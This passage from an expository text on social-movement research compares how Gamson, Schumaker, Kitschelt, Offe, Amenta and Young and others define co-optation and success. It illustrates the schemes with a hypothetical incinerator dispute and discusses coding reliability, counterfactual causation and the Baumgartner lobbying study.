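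Egypt's government offered far less. Since 1957 the state had included workers through one official union federation, which brought them job security and health services but no independence. Protests spread outside the federation from the mid-2000s, and independent unions multiplied after President Hosni Mubarak fell in 2011. These unions wanted a law legalizing them. In 2013, after a military coup, the new government appointed Kamal Abu Eita, head of one of the main independent federations, as minister of labor. It did not legalize the unions or make any other meaningful concession. Weipert-Fenner and Wolff see the appointment as an attempt to co-opt him and divide the movement.

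Gamson's rules make it less certain that this case also belongs in his cell, although it looks ideal. If Abu Eita gave up his place in the federation to become a minister, Gamson would not count the appointment as acceptance of the independent unions. Two of the governments after 2011 also raised the national minimum wage, a main demand of the earlier protests. A coder would have to decide whether the challenge was about wages or about legal unions before choosing a cell.

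The weak point of the inclusion and control scheme is that control is harder to observe than a law or a wage rate. Funding is some guide to who has control. Lipsky noticed that a protest group with outside funding has to choose its goals and tactics with the funder's likely objections in mind, even if the funder never objects. But nearly every organization depends on somebody. If a grant from the council compromises the residents' group, a grant from a wealthy opponent of the council might too, and the scheme gives no threshold for either.

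### Why an antagonist might want an independent partner

In *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, the political scientists Markus Holdo and Bo Bengtsson argue that a clever antagonist would not always absorb its critics if it could, contrary to what most writing on co-optation assumes. They define co-optation as the use of apparently cooperative practices to make contenders work with you "without giving them any new advantages". This definition combines absorption with Gamson's lack of gains. Co-optation in this sense creates a problem for the antagonist, because a group that no longer looks independent loses its credibility and becomes politically irrelevant, so its approval is of little use to the antagonist.

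Suppose people in the city think a new burning schedule is as likely to be safe as unsafe. They believe that the residents' group, if independent, would endorse a safe schedule nine times in ten and an unsafe one twice in ten. An independent group's endorsement should then raise their estimate that the schedule is safe from 50 percent to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82 percent. A captured group would endorse either kind of schedule nine times in ten, so its endorsement would leave the estimate at 50 percent.

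An antagonist that needs public trust therefore has a selfish reason to leave its critic alone. Holdo and Bengtsson call this arrangement mutually assured autonomy and argue that it occurs often. In *Power Games*, Holdo (2020) develops the idea for three phases of contact between elites and movements: preparation, the setting of terms, and confrontation. He grants for the sake of argument that elites act only to keep their power. Even so, in each phase they choose between co-optation and conditional cooperation, depending on whether legitimacy seems useful for their goals. When it does, a movement can bargain by threatening to withdraw its approval.

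The argument is persuasive when the public can tell whether a group is independent. When the public cannot tell, the antagonist does best with a partner it secretly controls. In the example above, a secretly captured group would endorse an unsafe schedule nine times in ten instead of two, and people who still believed the group was independent would trust its endorsement as much as before. Secret control is less useful if people suspect it, but it still works to some extent. If they think there is an even chance that the group is captured, its endorsement still raises their estimate that the schedule is safe to about 62 percent. Outsiders cannot always see informal control of the Argentine kind, which works through money and jobs.

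Holdo and Selznick also seem to disagree about legitimacy, but they are describing different losses. Selznick wrote that organizations use formal co-optation to gain legitimacy. The outsider gets no power over the decision but may remain free to criticize it. Holdo, who argues that co-optation destroys the legitimacy organizations are after, is concerned with the loss of that freedom. An adviser with no vote can still lend an organization credibility if she has an independent reputation. If the residents' chair sits on the committee, speaks her mind and loses every argument, the council can truthfully say that it consulted its fiercest critic. Holdo's incentive protects her freedom to speak and gives her a threat to use in bargaining, but it does not oblige the council to change the hours.

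### Where the definitions disagree

The incinerator dispute could continue in several ways that show how these definitions differ. In one, the chair votes against night burning at every meeting, the group keeps marching, and the hours stay the same. In another, the council shuts the furnaces at night and also starts paying the group's staff, on condition that the council approves the staff's public statements. In a third, the committee has met twice and has not yet discussed the hours.

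| | Gamson | Weipert-Fenner and Wolff | Holdo and Bengtsson |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gains, still independent | Co-optation | Liberal-democratic inclusion | Not co-optation |
| Real gains, loss of voice | Full response | Co-optation | Not co-optation |
| Two meetings into a long negotiation | Co-optation so far | Depends on whether the council tries to control the group | Not co-optation unless the council absorbs the group |

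Gamson's label is misleading for the independent group that gains nothing, because the group has given up only its members' time. Selznick might still have called this formal co-optation if the council created the seat to protect itself from criticism, but an observer would need evidence of that motive.

Gamson's table overrates the success of a group that wins its demand but loses its voice. The people downwind do breathe cleaner air, and an account that recorded only the group's subservience would leave out its main achievement. But the council can now silence its best-informed critic, so the group may be unable to object if the council proposes a second incinerator next year. Losing independence mostly affects later decisions, and a coder who stops recording outcomes soon after the first incinerator shuts down will miss those effects. Holdo and Bengtsson's definition also misses this case,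 because it requires that the group gain nothing.

The early negotiation is the hardest to classify under any definition, because the facts needed to classify it do not exist yet. A committee that is working slowly towards a decision looks much like one that the council created to avoid deciding. The difference matters a great deal to a protest group, though delay does the council almost no harm. In Lipsky's account of postponement, the group's members can rarely keep up intense activity for long, and the group may no longer exist by the time a study appears.

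In Egypt in 2011, for example, the labor minister, Ahmed El-Borei, brought representatives of the independent unions into the drafting of a law that would have guaranteed trade union freedom. An observer that year could reasonably have described this as a negotiation in progress. The government never enacted the draft, and it is still hard to say whether El-Borei was stalling or had lost to others in the government. Weipert-Fenner and Wolff acknowledge that their scheme treats the state as one actor with one strategy, which hides this kind of split within the government.

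Some signs can distinguish progress from delay before the outcome is known. A published deadline helps, as does an agreement on what will happen if the parties miss it. Another sign of progress is that the antagonist has already given up something it wanted to keep, such as an option to renew the contract for night burning. Friendly meetings are very weak evidence, since both a sincere council and a stalling one would hold them. How often recognized groups win something in later years is a separate empirical question, with its own evidence.

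### From the outcome back to the process

A co-opted outcome shows only that, by the date of coding, the group had a seat but had not won the gains it wanted. The reason might be absorption, but it could equally be honest disagreement, a shortage of money, a rival with better informal access, or a negotiation that is still going on. Without knowing how common each of these is among groups with seats, a researcher cannot conclude from the outcome alone that absorption is the most likely explanation.

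A full response doesn't rule out absorption either, as the *piqueteros* show. Thorough co-optation may even move a group out of the co-opted cell. Suppose the residents start by demanding an end to night burning. After two years on the committee, they ask only for a filter the council was already planning to buy, and they get it. A coder who compares the group's gains with its current demands will record a full response. To avoid this, the coder has to list the demands the group had before it took the seat and score its gains against that list.

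Besides changes in the group's demands and protests, an observer would want to know what share of the group's income comes from the antagonist, and when the group has publicly opposed the antagonist even though doing so hurt the group. Even a sharp fall in protest is ambiguous. Lipsky thought that people who receive repeated gestures but see no change in their material conditions may reasonably lose interest in politics altogether. The marches would then stop because the members had given up, even though the chair had conceded nothing.

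Comparing the group with a similar one that refused a seat helps, since both would face the same public weariness and the same budget. Argentina had groups of both kinds, and those that stayed outside kept blocking roads while many of those that cooperated stopped. But the groups had largely chosen for themselves whether to cooperate, and an organization that already preferred talks to roadblocks was more likely to accept the government's offer. It might have stopped blocking roads anyway.

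## What finer measures replaced the two-way division?

A researcher who compares groups that took seats with groups that refused them has to measure how far each group got. Gamson's scheme records only whether each group won acceptance and whether it won new advantages, yes or no. Residents who oppose night burning therefore get the same score for new advantages whether the council debates the practice and votes to keep it or never discusses it. Later scholars added measures that distinguish such cases. Some went further and argued that Gamson should have looked less at the group's program and more at what people received, and that acceptance hardly counts as a result.

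### Levels of response

In 1975, the year Gamson's book appeared, the political scientist Paul Schumaker divided government responses to protest into five levels. Paul Burstein, Rachel Einwohner and Jocelyn Hollander adopted his levels in a chapter of Jenkins and Klandermans's *The Politics of Social Protest* (1995) because they thought Gamson had left out the political process between a group's first challenge and any change in policy. They added structural change as a sixth type.

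| Level | What the government does | Example from American politics | How the residents could stall there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Hears the group's concerns | Members of the group testify before Congress | The committee listens to the chair but never schedules a debate |
| Agenda | Puts the demand on its formal agenda | A senator introduces the bill the group wants | The council debates night burning and votes to keep it |
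| Policy | Adopts a measure that matches the demand | Congress passes the bill | The council bans night burning but hires no inspector |
| Output | Puts the measure into effect | Officials enforce the law as the group wanted | The furnaces close at night, but the operator burns more in the evening and the smoke lingers |
| Impact | Relieves the original grievance | The law has its intended consequences | The air improves, but the residents have no more say over the next incinerator |
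| Structural change | Changes the rules so that movements have more influence | Congress bans the literacy tests that kept Black citizens from voting | A later council changes the rules back |

Structural change does not have to come last. A council could reform its rules before it does anything about smoke. The benefits can also spread well beyond the people the challenger represents. Burstein and colleagues point out that the end of literacy tests also made voting easier for white citizens with little schooling.

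Under Gamson's scheme, a group that got no further than access and one that lost a vote after a full debate would both count as co-opted. An unenforced ban is harder to classify. Burstein and colleagues treat the adoption of a policy as what Gamson would have called a new advantage, so a group with a seat and a useless ban would count as having won a full response. On a strict reading of Gamson's definition, though, the people downwind have gained nothing, and the group is still co-opted. Schumaker's levels let a coder record success at policy and failure at output without deciding which reading is right.

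Separate levels also suggest that a group can stall without having been tamed, because different levels may require different resources. In a 1978 study of urban riots, Carol Mueller found that violence won symbolic reassurances more often than actual change. In Gamson's own data, group size was linked more to access than to policy. Getting officials to enforce a law often takes lawyers and technical experts who can monitor an agency for years, and a group that won its seat through large protests may not have them.

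There is little evidence on how common this is. Most of the studies that Burstein and colleagues reviewed looked at policy, fewer looked at access, and very few looked at the other levels. They attribute this imbalance partly to how scholars define movements. If a movement consists of outsiders, a group with regular access to officials no longer qualifies, and movement researchers lose interest in it. Yet the later progress of such groups would reveal the most about what a group gains from access.

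### Procedure, substance and structure

The category of structural change comes from the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt, whose *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compared anti-nuclear movements in four democracies and distinguished procedural, substantive and structural gains. Giugni equates procedural gains with Gamson's acceptance and substantive gains with new advantages. Structural gains, which have no counterpart in Gamson's table, change the conditions in which movements act, for example by bringing down a government. Edwin Amenta and Michael Young, in a chapter of Giugni, McAdam and Tilly's *How Social Movements Matter* (1999), note that the structural gain in Kitschelt's study was a new political party.

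The extra category fixes a fault in Gamson's definitions, which count both women's suffrage and a single cash payment as new advantages, even though only the vote gives women a means of winning other things later. Kitschelt also expected structural pressure to be strongest in political systems that were closed and slow to change, because refusing to change one policy can lead people to question the whole regime. An antagonist that accepted this reasoning would have a motive to grant procedural gains early.

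Scholars classify these outcomes differently. Fuller uses only Kitschelt's substantive and structural categories. She counts access and agenda-setting as substantive outcomes, and inclusion in decision-making as a structural one. The residents' place on the committee is therefore a procedural gain in Giugni's version but a structural gain in Fuller's, in the same category as the vote. A reader who learns only that a group won a "structural gain" cannot tell whether the political system changed or one person joined a committee.

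The sociologist Claus Offe distinguished three kinds of success, according to Suh's *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond* (2012). Success is substantive when policy matches a movement's demands, procedural when the movement takes part in making policy, and political when parties or state institutions recognize it as representing collective interests. Gamson's acceptance covers both procedural and political success. Separating them helps with a group like the early American unions, which an employer might recognize in a contract but exclude from its investment decisions.

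### What the beneficiary received

Gamson's definition of new advantages refers to the beneficiary, but in practice he measured success against the challenger's own program. According to Amenta and Young, he counted a group as successful if most of its program came about within fifteen years of the challenge's end. They accept that this gives a researcher a clear focus, but object that a program can be a poor guide to how much people gained.

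Suppose one group demands that the furnaces close for eight hours a night and gets three, while another demands one hour and gets it. Judged by their own programs, the first group mostly failed and the second succeeded completely, even though the first won its neighbors two more hours of clean air a night. By the same standard, nearly every radical movement in a Western democracy counts as a failure, whatever it changed.

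Amenta and Young propose a standard based on collective goods, which are advantages that go to a whole group and are hard to withhold from members who took no part in winning them. Examples include cleaner air and a pension that every older person can claim. The more valuable the collective goods a challenge brings its beneficiaries, the greater its impact. Benefits that reach only the leaders or active members count only if they lead to benefits for the rest of the group.

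Their main example is the Townsend Movement, the pension campaign of the 1930s. Its plan would have paid recipients $200 a month if they gave up work and spent the money within the month. The movement had about a million members at its peak in 1936 and also campaigned for state versions, known as "baby" Townsend Plans. Neither Congress nor any state passed the plan, so the movement won no new advantages when judged by its program.

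Politicians did pay the Townsend Movement some attention. California's legislature could formally ask Congress to pass the movement's plan. The movement wanted these requests, and they pleased its most devoted followers. Frank Merriam, a conservative candidate for governor, endorsed the plan in 1934. If a coder took such gestures as signs of acceptance, the movement would count as co-opted under the program standard.

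To apply the collective goods standard, a researcher first identifies the beneficiary. Amenta and Young choose older people, who provided most of the movement's support and would have received the pensions, although the movement claimed that its plan would end unemployment and so help everyone. The researcher then identifies the benefits in the program. The pension was clearly a benefit, while the ban on working was arguably a burden. Finally, the researcher looks for benefits that the program did not include.

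The Social Security Act of 1935 created two programs for older people. Old-Age Assistance gave states federal grants to support older people in need, and by 1939 every state had such a program. Old-Age Insurance was the national program that Americans now call social security. Congress improved the act for older people in 1939 and again in 1950, by which time the movement had decayed. If the movement helped bring about these programs, Amenta and Young write, it ranks among the most influential challengers in American history. It would then move from the bottom row of Gamson's table to the top.

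The Depression could have produced both the pension movement and the pensions, and Amenta and Young's chapter leaves open whether the movement caused them. *Age for Leisure?* (2005) went further, examining state-level data on Old-Age Assistance in the 1930s and 1940s and a 1939 Senate vote on generous pensions, while controlling for public opinion. *Social Movements and "Social Security"* (2022), by Amenta and a co-author, identifies six episodes in which the movement had broad influence over legislation.

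A collective goods standard can also measure harm. In the 1934 race for governor of California, Merriam's opponent, Upton Sinclair, promised pensions of $50 a month. The Townsend Movement opposed Sinclair because he would not endorse its plan. Merriam endorsed it knowing he would not have to carry it out, since a governor could not enact a federal pension. By helping Merriam, the movement may have left older Californians worse off than if it had stayed out of the race. Gamson's scale cannot record such a result because its lowest value is zero.

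Benefits also differ in how long they last. Amenta and Young put one-time gains at the lowest level. Their example is the bonuses that American veterans of the First World War received early, in 1936 instead of 1945. The early payment did not entitle veterans of later wars to anything. The middle level consists of benefits that continue unless somebody acts to stop them, such as pensions under a permanent law. The highest level consists of gains that make the group's future campaigns more productive, including the right to vote.

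At that highest level, access can be a collective good. Amenta and Young would not count a union leader's access to an employer, but they might count bargaining rights that all workers in an industry exercise through democratic decisions. By the same reasoning, the chair's appointment to the air-quality committee is not a collective good, but a new right for everyone downwind to elect a member of the committee would be.

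Burstein and colleagues preferred to measure success by a group's formally stated goals, because these are public, researchers can date them and track changes in them, and most other studies use them. Amenta and Young also start with the group's stated program, but they then have to decide what else is in its interest, which they admit is difficult. For animal rights campaigns, it is not obvious whether the beneficiaries are the animals or the people who care about them.

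The broader collective goods standard also makes the problem of token gains worse, because even a few trees planted downwind could count as a benefit. Amenta and Young would respond by estimating how much the benefit is worth. Social security was a very large substitute for the Townsend Plan, and a row of trees is a very small substitute for clean air at night, but a yes-or-no coding would treat them alike. The standard therefore needs a scale of value to be useful here.

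### The stages of a law

To find out where a challenger had an effect, Amenta and Young divide lawmaking into setting the agenda, writing the content of a bill and passing it. Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010), in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, add implementation. Getting an issue onto the agenda raises the chance that people will receive some benefit, though the size of that benefit is not yet known. The content of the bill determines the kind and size of the benefit. At the passage stage, a challenger can win over individual legislators. Secure implementation makes the benefit more likely to continue.

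Amenta and Young describe influence at any stage as an increase in the expected value of collective benefits. A simplified calculation shows how the stages combine. Let *a* be the chance that the council takes up night burning, *p* the chance that it then passes a bylaw, *h* the number of hours a night that the bylaw closes the furnaces, and *c* the share of those hours in which the operator obeys. The expected gain in smoke-free hours per night is

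*a* × *p* × *h* × *c*.

With a 20 percent chance of reaching the agenda, a 50 percent chance of passage, a four-hour closure and full compliance, the expected gain is 0.4 hours. If the marches raise the agenda chance to 60 percent, the expected gain triples to 1.2 hours. If the residents instead persuade the drafters to write in an eight-hour closure, but the tougher bylaw has only a 20 percent chance of passing, the expected gain falls from 0.4 to 0.32 hours. If the operator ignores the bylaw, the gain is zero, regardless of the group's success at earlier stages.

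The same tactics may not work at every stage. Amenta and colleagues report that protest has its greatest influence on the agenda. Suh likewise writes that disruption often helps to get an issue onto the agenda, while negotiation and persuasion may suit enactment and implementation better. If this is right, the residents would get most from a committee seat after the council has taken up night burning. A group that stopped marching in return for a seat before then would lose its best means of getting its issue onto the agenda.

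Separating the stages may also explain why studies of the same movement disagree. Kolb, in *Protest and Opportunities*, compares two studies of how the American civil rights movement affected equal employment opportunity laws. Burstein counted the bills' sponsors and found no influence of protest. Wayne Santoro scored how comprehensive the bills were and found a strong influence. Kolb concludes that one can't usefully compare the results. They may both be correct, since protest could have made the bills stronger without attracting more sponsors.

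A law also carries ideas about the people it covers, and the 2022 paper on the pension movement treats these as a separate outcome. A bylaw could describe people downwind as residents with a right to clean air, or as households that have complained. The news media also interpret a law when it passes, which the paper calls its "discursive ratification". Amenta and a co-author argue that these ideas and interpretations are harder for a mass movement to influence than agendas, votes or the size of payments. The pension movement influenced the ideas in the policy or the coverage in only some of the six episodes, and its actions sometimes backfired. The movement had influenced legislation in all six, so these episodes can't show whether a movement that wins no benefits might still change how people talk about its cause.

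### Is acceptance still worth recording?

Many of these later measures leave acceptance out. Amenta and Young argue that recognition does not by itself help the people a group represents, and that it may lead the group to betray them. Amenta and colleagues make the more practical argument that democratic states generally recognize challenging organizations. If 19 out of 20 groups can get a hearing, recording hearings distinguishes only one group from the rest, and almost every group that wins nothing else will look co-opted.

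Another objection, drawn from Goldstone, is that people already active in politics often protest too, so groups do not simply move from outside politics to inside it. Environmental activists became members of the German parliament and ministers, and leaders of the movement for AIDS research took seats on government regulatory bodies. The American civil rights and women's movements continued to protest long after winning voting rights. Goldstone suggests that combining protest with conventional tactics may work best.

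These examples count against the belief that acceptance normally ends protest, but less against Gamson's measure, because none of his four signs of acceptance requires a group to stop protesting. A coder can record that a group holds a seat even if it still demonstrates.

Amenta and Young's objection is also weaker than it seems, because a place on the agenda does not help anyone in itself either. They count an agenda place as an impact because it makes benefits more likely, and a seat could do the same. They think a seat might also make benefits less likely, and that only research can settle which effect is more common. But researchers can't study those effects without recording who has seats. In a 1989 reanalysis of Gamson's data, Charles Ragin treated access as a condition that might influence new advantages, rather than as a form of success, which seems the better use of the information.

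Democracies do not accept everyone either. Ruud Koopmans and Paul Statham, in another chapter of *How Social Movements Matter*, place the extreme right in Italy and in Germany at opposite poles of acceptance. In Germany, no established party would cooperate with the extreme right even locally, and the security agency routinely monitored its three parties as enemies of the constitution. Koopmans and Statham add that the policies the extreme right obtained in the two countries did not necessarily differ as much. Suh cites a study by Thomas Rochon and Daniel Mazmanian in which American environmental movements gained access to policymaking and anti-nuclear movements did not.

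Stronger forms of acceptance vary more than a hearing does. Amenta and colleagues keep a modified version of Gamson's inclusion, in which challengers gain state positions by election or appointment, because people in these positions can help bring collective benefits. In the United States, appointment to an agency or a special commission is far more common than election. Amenta and colleagues warn against confusing members of the challenging group with members of the population it speaks for. If the council gave its committee seat to someone who lives downwind but has never belonged to the residents' group, the group would not have been included.

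In a democracy, a coder should probably require more than an invitation to speak before recording acceptance. A useful record would state which post the group holds, whether the person in it still belongs to the group, and what the post allows that person to decide.

### One group under every scheme

Suppose the residents' campaign has lasted three years. The group's chair now sits on the air-quality committee and still leads the group. At her urging, the council debated night burning and passed a bylaw that closes the furnaces from midnight to four, although the group had asked for ten to six. The council hired no inspector, and the operator burns all night. The council also gave every household downwind an indoor air filter, which the group had never requested. The filters make bedrooms less smoky, but households must pay for replacements. A local newspaper called them a gift to people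 who complain. None of these changes would have happened without the group, but the rules about who decides are the same as before.

The filters cause most of the disagreement. They are not part of the group's program, so they add little to its score under Gamson's rules, but nothing else in three years has helped the people downwind.

| Scheme | How a coder would record the residents' group |
|---|---|
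| Gamson | Acceptance without new advantages, since most of the program is unmet: co-optation |
| Schumaker's levels, with the addition by Burstein and colleagues | Access and agenda reached; policy partly reached; no output from the bylaw; some impact through the filters; no structural change |
| Kitschelt, as Giugni maps the categories | A procedural gain from the seat, small substantive gains and no structural gain |
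| Offe | Political and procedural success, with little substantive success |
| Collective goods (Amenta and Young) | A one-time benefit from the filters; the seat does not count |
| Legislative stages (Amenta and colleagues) | The bylaw reached the agenda and passed, but with weak content and no implementation |
| Inclusion in a state position (Amenta and colleagues) | Included, because an active member holds an appointed place |
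| Policy ideas and news coverage (Amenta and the co-author) | Unfavorable coverage of the filters; the ideas in the bylaw depend on its wording |

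## How can coders agree on an outcome and show that the seat mattered?

Coders who use the same scheme can still disagree about a case. One might call the residents' campaign co-opted because nobody enforces the bylaw, while another counts the air filters as a gain and calls it a full response. Researchers can prevent much of this disagreement by settling a few questions before they look at any outcomes. But agreement on the outcome would still not show whether the group's seat affected it.

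### Which group, and which demands

Suppose two groups oppose night burning at an incinerator. One sits on the air-quality committee. The other refuses to join and blocks the incinerator's gates. The council then closes the furnaces at night. A coder who treats each organization as a case would record a full response for the committee group and preemption for the blockaders. A coder who treats the movement as one case would record a full response, although half of the movement has no seat. Giugni notes that Gamson's typology focused research on organizations, although several movements protesting in the same period may achieve more together than any single group. But a movement is hard to score because its leaders often disagree about which goal to pursue.

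For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials about 98 issues in US federal policy between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years. They grouped everyone who wanted the same result on an issue into one "side", whether or not those people worked together, and counted 214 sides. Because a policy change affects everyone on a side but a seat belongs to one organization, a coder should record acceptance for each organization and new advantages for the whole side.

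Under this rule, two groups on the same side always get the same policy, so comparing them cannot show whether a seat brought gains. To find that out, a researcher has to compare different sides or different issues. Comparing the committee group with the blockaders might still show how a seat changes a group's tactics.

The safest list of original demands for coders to score a group's gains against is the last one the group published before the antagonist first offered it a seat. A list from the day the group joined may come too late, because a group can soften its demands to get the offer. Some changes have good reasons, such as new evidence about which waste causes the worst smoke, so it is worth scoring both the old list and the new one to see how much of the group's apparent success came from asking for less. If the residents first asked for an eight-hour closure, later asked for two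 hours and got two, they won 25 percent of their original demand and 100 percent of their current one.

The starting policy needs a date as well. Hojnacki, Baumgartner and colleagues (2008) set one in *Advocacy Behavior and Conflict Expansion in Policy Debates*, a paper from the same lobbying project. For legislation, they used the policy in force before the start of the session of Congress in which they identified the issue. For regulation, they used the policy in place at the start of that calendar year.

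Comparing the outcome with the starting policy can hide a gain if things were about to get worse, even when coders have dated that policy correctly. Suppose one furnace burns for eight hours a night, and the operator's contract will automatically add a second in January. The chair persuades the council to cancel the second furnace. People downwind still breathe the smoke of eight furnace-hours a night, but without the cancellation it would have been sixteen. Researchers call the result that follows if nobody adopts a new policy the reversion point, and *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) reports that assessments of lobbying success differ depending on whether they account for it.

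The political scientist Hanspeter Kriesi allowed for such cases by distinguishing between preventing "new disadvantages" and winning new advantages. Gamson's definition covers only new advantages, so a strict coder would still call the residents co-opted. Coders could correct this by recording prevented losses separately. They would need to require a written plan, contract or bill that would have made things worse, because otherwise every group with a seat could claim to have prevented something.

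### Whose judgment, how much and by when

Neither party to a dispute is a good judge of who won. Suh points out that activists can assess the same result differently. Movement leaders have reason to exaggerate what they achieved, but they may also play it down to keep supporters from becoming complacent. The council might boast of its generosity to one audience and tell another that it never gives in to pressure. Coders should rely on the furnace log and the air monitors instead. Two people should code each case separately, and whoever scores the gains should work from a file that leaves out whether the group had a seat. Otherwise, a coder who expects seats to be worthless may judge a seated group's gains more harshly.

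To account for partial gains, Baumgartner and colleagues graded policy change as significant, modest or none. A significant change was likely to have a large effect on the people concerned, and usually gave the advocates of change most or all of what they wanted. A modest change gave them a small part. In one modest case, health professionals wanted standard insurance to cover hearing tests for infants. In 1999, Congress paid for 22 grants to states, worth roughly $150,000 each and about $3.3 million in total, to begin helping with the cost. The advocates regarded this as a first step.

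Gamson's table has no middle grade, so a coder using it has to put the hearing tests in one row or the other. Running the analysis twice, counting modest changes as gains the first time and as no gains the second, shows whether the conclusion depends on the threshold. If it does, readers should know that. A purely symbolic act, such as a council resolution in praise of clean air, should count as no gain unless it changes something for the people downwind.

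The choice of a closing date can matter as much. Baumgartner and colleagues recorded outcomes after two years and again after four.

| Policy outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

A researcher who stopped after two years would have missed most of the change on those last ten issues. Some gains come even later. Suh cites Thomas Rochon and Daniel Mazmanian's observation that governments may adopt the policies a movement fought for after the movement is no longer active.

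Gains can also disappear. In 1997, the chief lawyer of the US Interior Department ruled that a mining company could have only one ore-processing site for each mineral claim, and environmentalists praised the decision. By the end of 1999, the industry had persuaded Congress to exempt one large proposed mine in Washington state. After George W. Bush became president in 2001, his appointees rescinded the restriction. The educational reforms that followed the French student protests of 1968 also vanished soon after the movement faded. A coder can account for late gains and lost ones by choosing two or three dates in advance, such as two, five and ten years after the challenge began, and recording which gains are in force on each.

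### How a few recodings change a small category

These rules matter most when one category is small. Suppose coders classify 25 groups that won acceptance, 20 as full responses and 5 as co-opted. A historian then shows that 2 of the 20 had gained nothing. The full-response category shrinks by 10 percent, but the co-opted category grows by 40 percent, from 5 to 7, and its share of accepted groups rises from 20 to 28 percent.

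Even careful coding can leave a small category with a large share of errors. Suppose coders misjudge gains in one case out of ten, in either direction. On average, they would wrongly move 2 of the 20 full responses into the co-opted category and 0.5 of the 5 co-opted cases out of it. The category would then contain 6.5 groups on average, and nearly a third would be errors. Anyone who studied it to learn what co-opted groups have in common would partly be studying groups that had won gains.

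A high rate of agreement between coders can hide the problem. Suppose two coders each call 5 of the 25 groups co-opted, but only 3 names appear on both lists. They agree on 21 cases, or 84 percent, because they also agree on 18 of the full responses. If they had handed out the same labels at random, they would still have agreed in 0.2² + 0.8², or 68 percent, of cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

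(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

The two coders achieved only half of the possible agreement beyond chance, and they disagreed about four of the seven groups that either of them called co-opted. A study of co-opted groups should therefore name every case in the category, and those that nearly qualified, so that readers can check whether a finding holds if two or three cases are reclassified.

### What would have happened without the seat

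Gamson's new advantages can have any cause, so crediting them to the challenger requires a further test. Amenta and colleagues write that to establish a movement's impact, a researcher has to show that the benefits would not have appeared without the movement or without particular things it did. To test the effect of a seat, the researcher has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the same group had run the same campaign without a place on the committee. The marches may have won the night closure by themselves, in which case the seat made no difference. The committee's slow timetable may even have delayed the closure.

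Nobody can observe what would have happened if the council had never offered the seat, and what did happen often suggests the wrong cause. Amenta and colleagues describe John Skrentny's research on US affirmative action rules. Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians benefited from the Labor Department's regulations, although their organizations had made little effort to obtain the benefits. White ethnic groups sought the same benefits but did not get them. A coder who looked only at outcomes would wrongly credit the first three groups' organizations with effective lobbying.

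A third factor can also produce both the protest and the gain. Sarah Soule and co-authors used US data from 1956 to 1979 to test the common view that the women's movement had increased support in Congress for women's issues. According to Suh, they found that the link was spurious, because women's growing participation in the labor force had both helped the movement and improved women's status. Giugni urges similar caution about a case that looks far simpler. In 1995, Greenpeace called for a boycott of Shell over its plan to destroy the Brent Spar oil installation in the North Sea. Sales fell, and Shell abandoned the plan. Giugni points out that one cannot rule out in advance that Shell changed its mind because of a third party, such as a senior politician, rather than the boycott.

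The effect of a seat is also hard to judge because antagonists do not hand out seats at random. A council is more likely to invite a group that asks for shorter burning hours than one that wants to close the incinerator, and it can grant the smaller request more easily. If the council has already decided to buy cleaner furnaces, it loses nothing by inviting the residents to help plan the change. In both cases, groups with seats would gain more than groups without them even if the seats had no effect.

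Selection can also make seats look worse than they are. A council under heavy pressure may invite its most dangerous critics, whose demands are the hardest to meet. Similarly, Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no correlation between a side's resources and its success. One reason they give is that a strong effort by one side provokes a strong effort by its opponents, and sides with more resources did report more active opposition. The weak correlation therefore doesn't show that money is useless, just as poor results for challengers seated by councils under pressure wouldn't show that seats are.

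### How often policy changes at all

A group that holds a seat for two years and gains nothing may seem to have been tricked. Whether that suspicion is reasonable depends on how often anyone changes policy in two years, and famous campaigns are a poor guide. Baumgartner and colleagues designed their sample to include obscure failures. They drew organizations at random from lobbying registrations, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the federal issue he or she had worked on most recently. The answers ranged from trade relations with China to payment rates for social workers in nursing facilities.

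Policy had not changed on 69 percent of these issues after two years, and it had not changed on 59 percent after four. Many of the people pressing for change were very well connected, and about 40 percent of all advocates were government officials. Hojnacki and colleagues count 133 sides that wanted to change existing policy and 81 that defended it. The challengers were generally more active, but defenders had the advantage because they often needed only to wait.

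A short calculation shows how much this matters for judging a seat. Suppose an observer believes that half of all seats are tokens that never bring a gain, and that the rest carry the ordinary chance of policy change in this sample, which was 31 percent after two years. If a group gains nothing in that time, the probability that it holds a token seat is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.69), or about 59 percent.

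Two fruitless years have raised the observer's estimate only from 50 to 59 percent, and four would raise it to 63. If policy normally changed 90 percent of the time, two fruitless years would have raised it to 91 percent. The 59 and 63 percent figures are probably too high, because a change on an issue is not always the change a particular group wanted. On 22 of the 98 issues, several sides wanted change and worked against one another.

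The study also provides some of the evidence pluralists would want on how often established groups lose. But it is an imperfect benchmark for protest groups, because citizen groups made up only about a quarter of the organizations and the sample leans towards issues that involved Congress. A group that has to protest to get a hearing probably faces worse odds than a trade association.

The position of the president's administration mattered more than the resources of any interest group. A typical side seeking change had an estimated 24 percent chance of getting at least a modest change within two years when the administration was not defending existing policy, and a 6 percent chance when it was. This makes the effect of a seat harder to estimate, because an administration that favors a group's demand has reason both to give the group a seat and to change the policy.

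### Three ways of measuring influence

Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, reviews three methods researchers have used to try to identify what caused an outcome: process tracing, attributed influence and preference attainment.

Process tracing means following a decision step by step to see whether the group's actions led to it. To test whether a seat mattered, the researcher would want the draft bylaw from before the chair joined the committee, the minutes of the meeting where she objected to it, and the next draft. Amenta and colleagues set a demanding standard for such evidence. It should show that the challenger changed leaders' plans, the content of a proposal, the votes that decided it, or the way officials carried it out.

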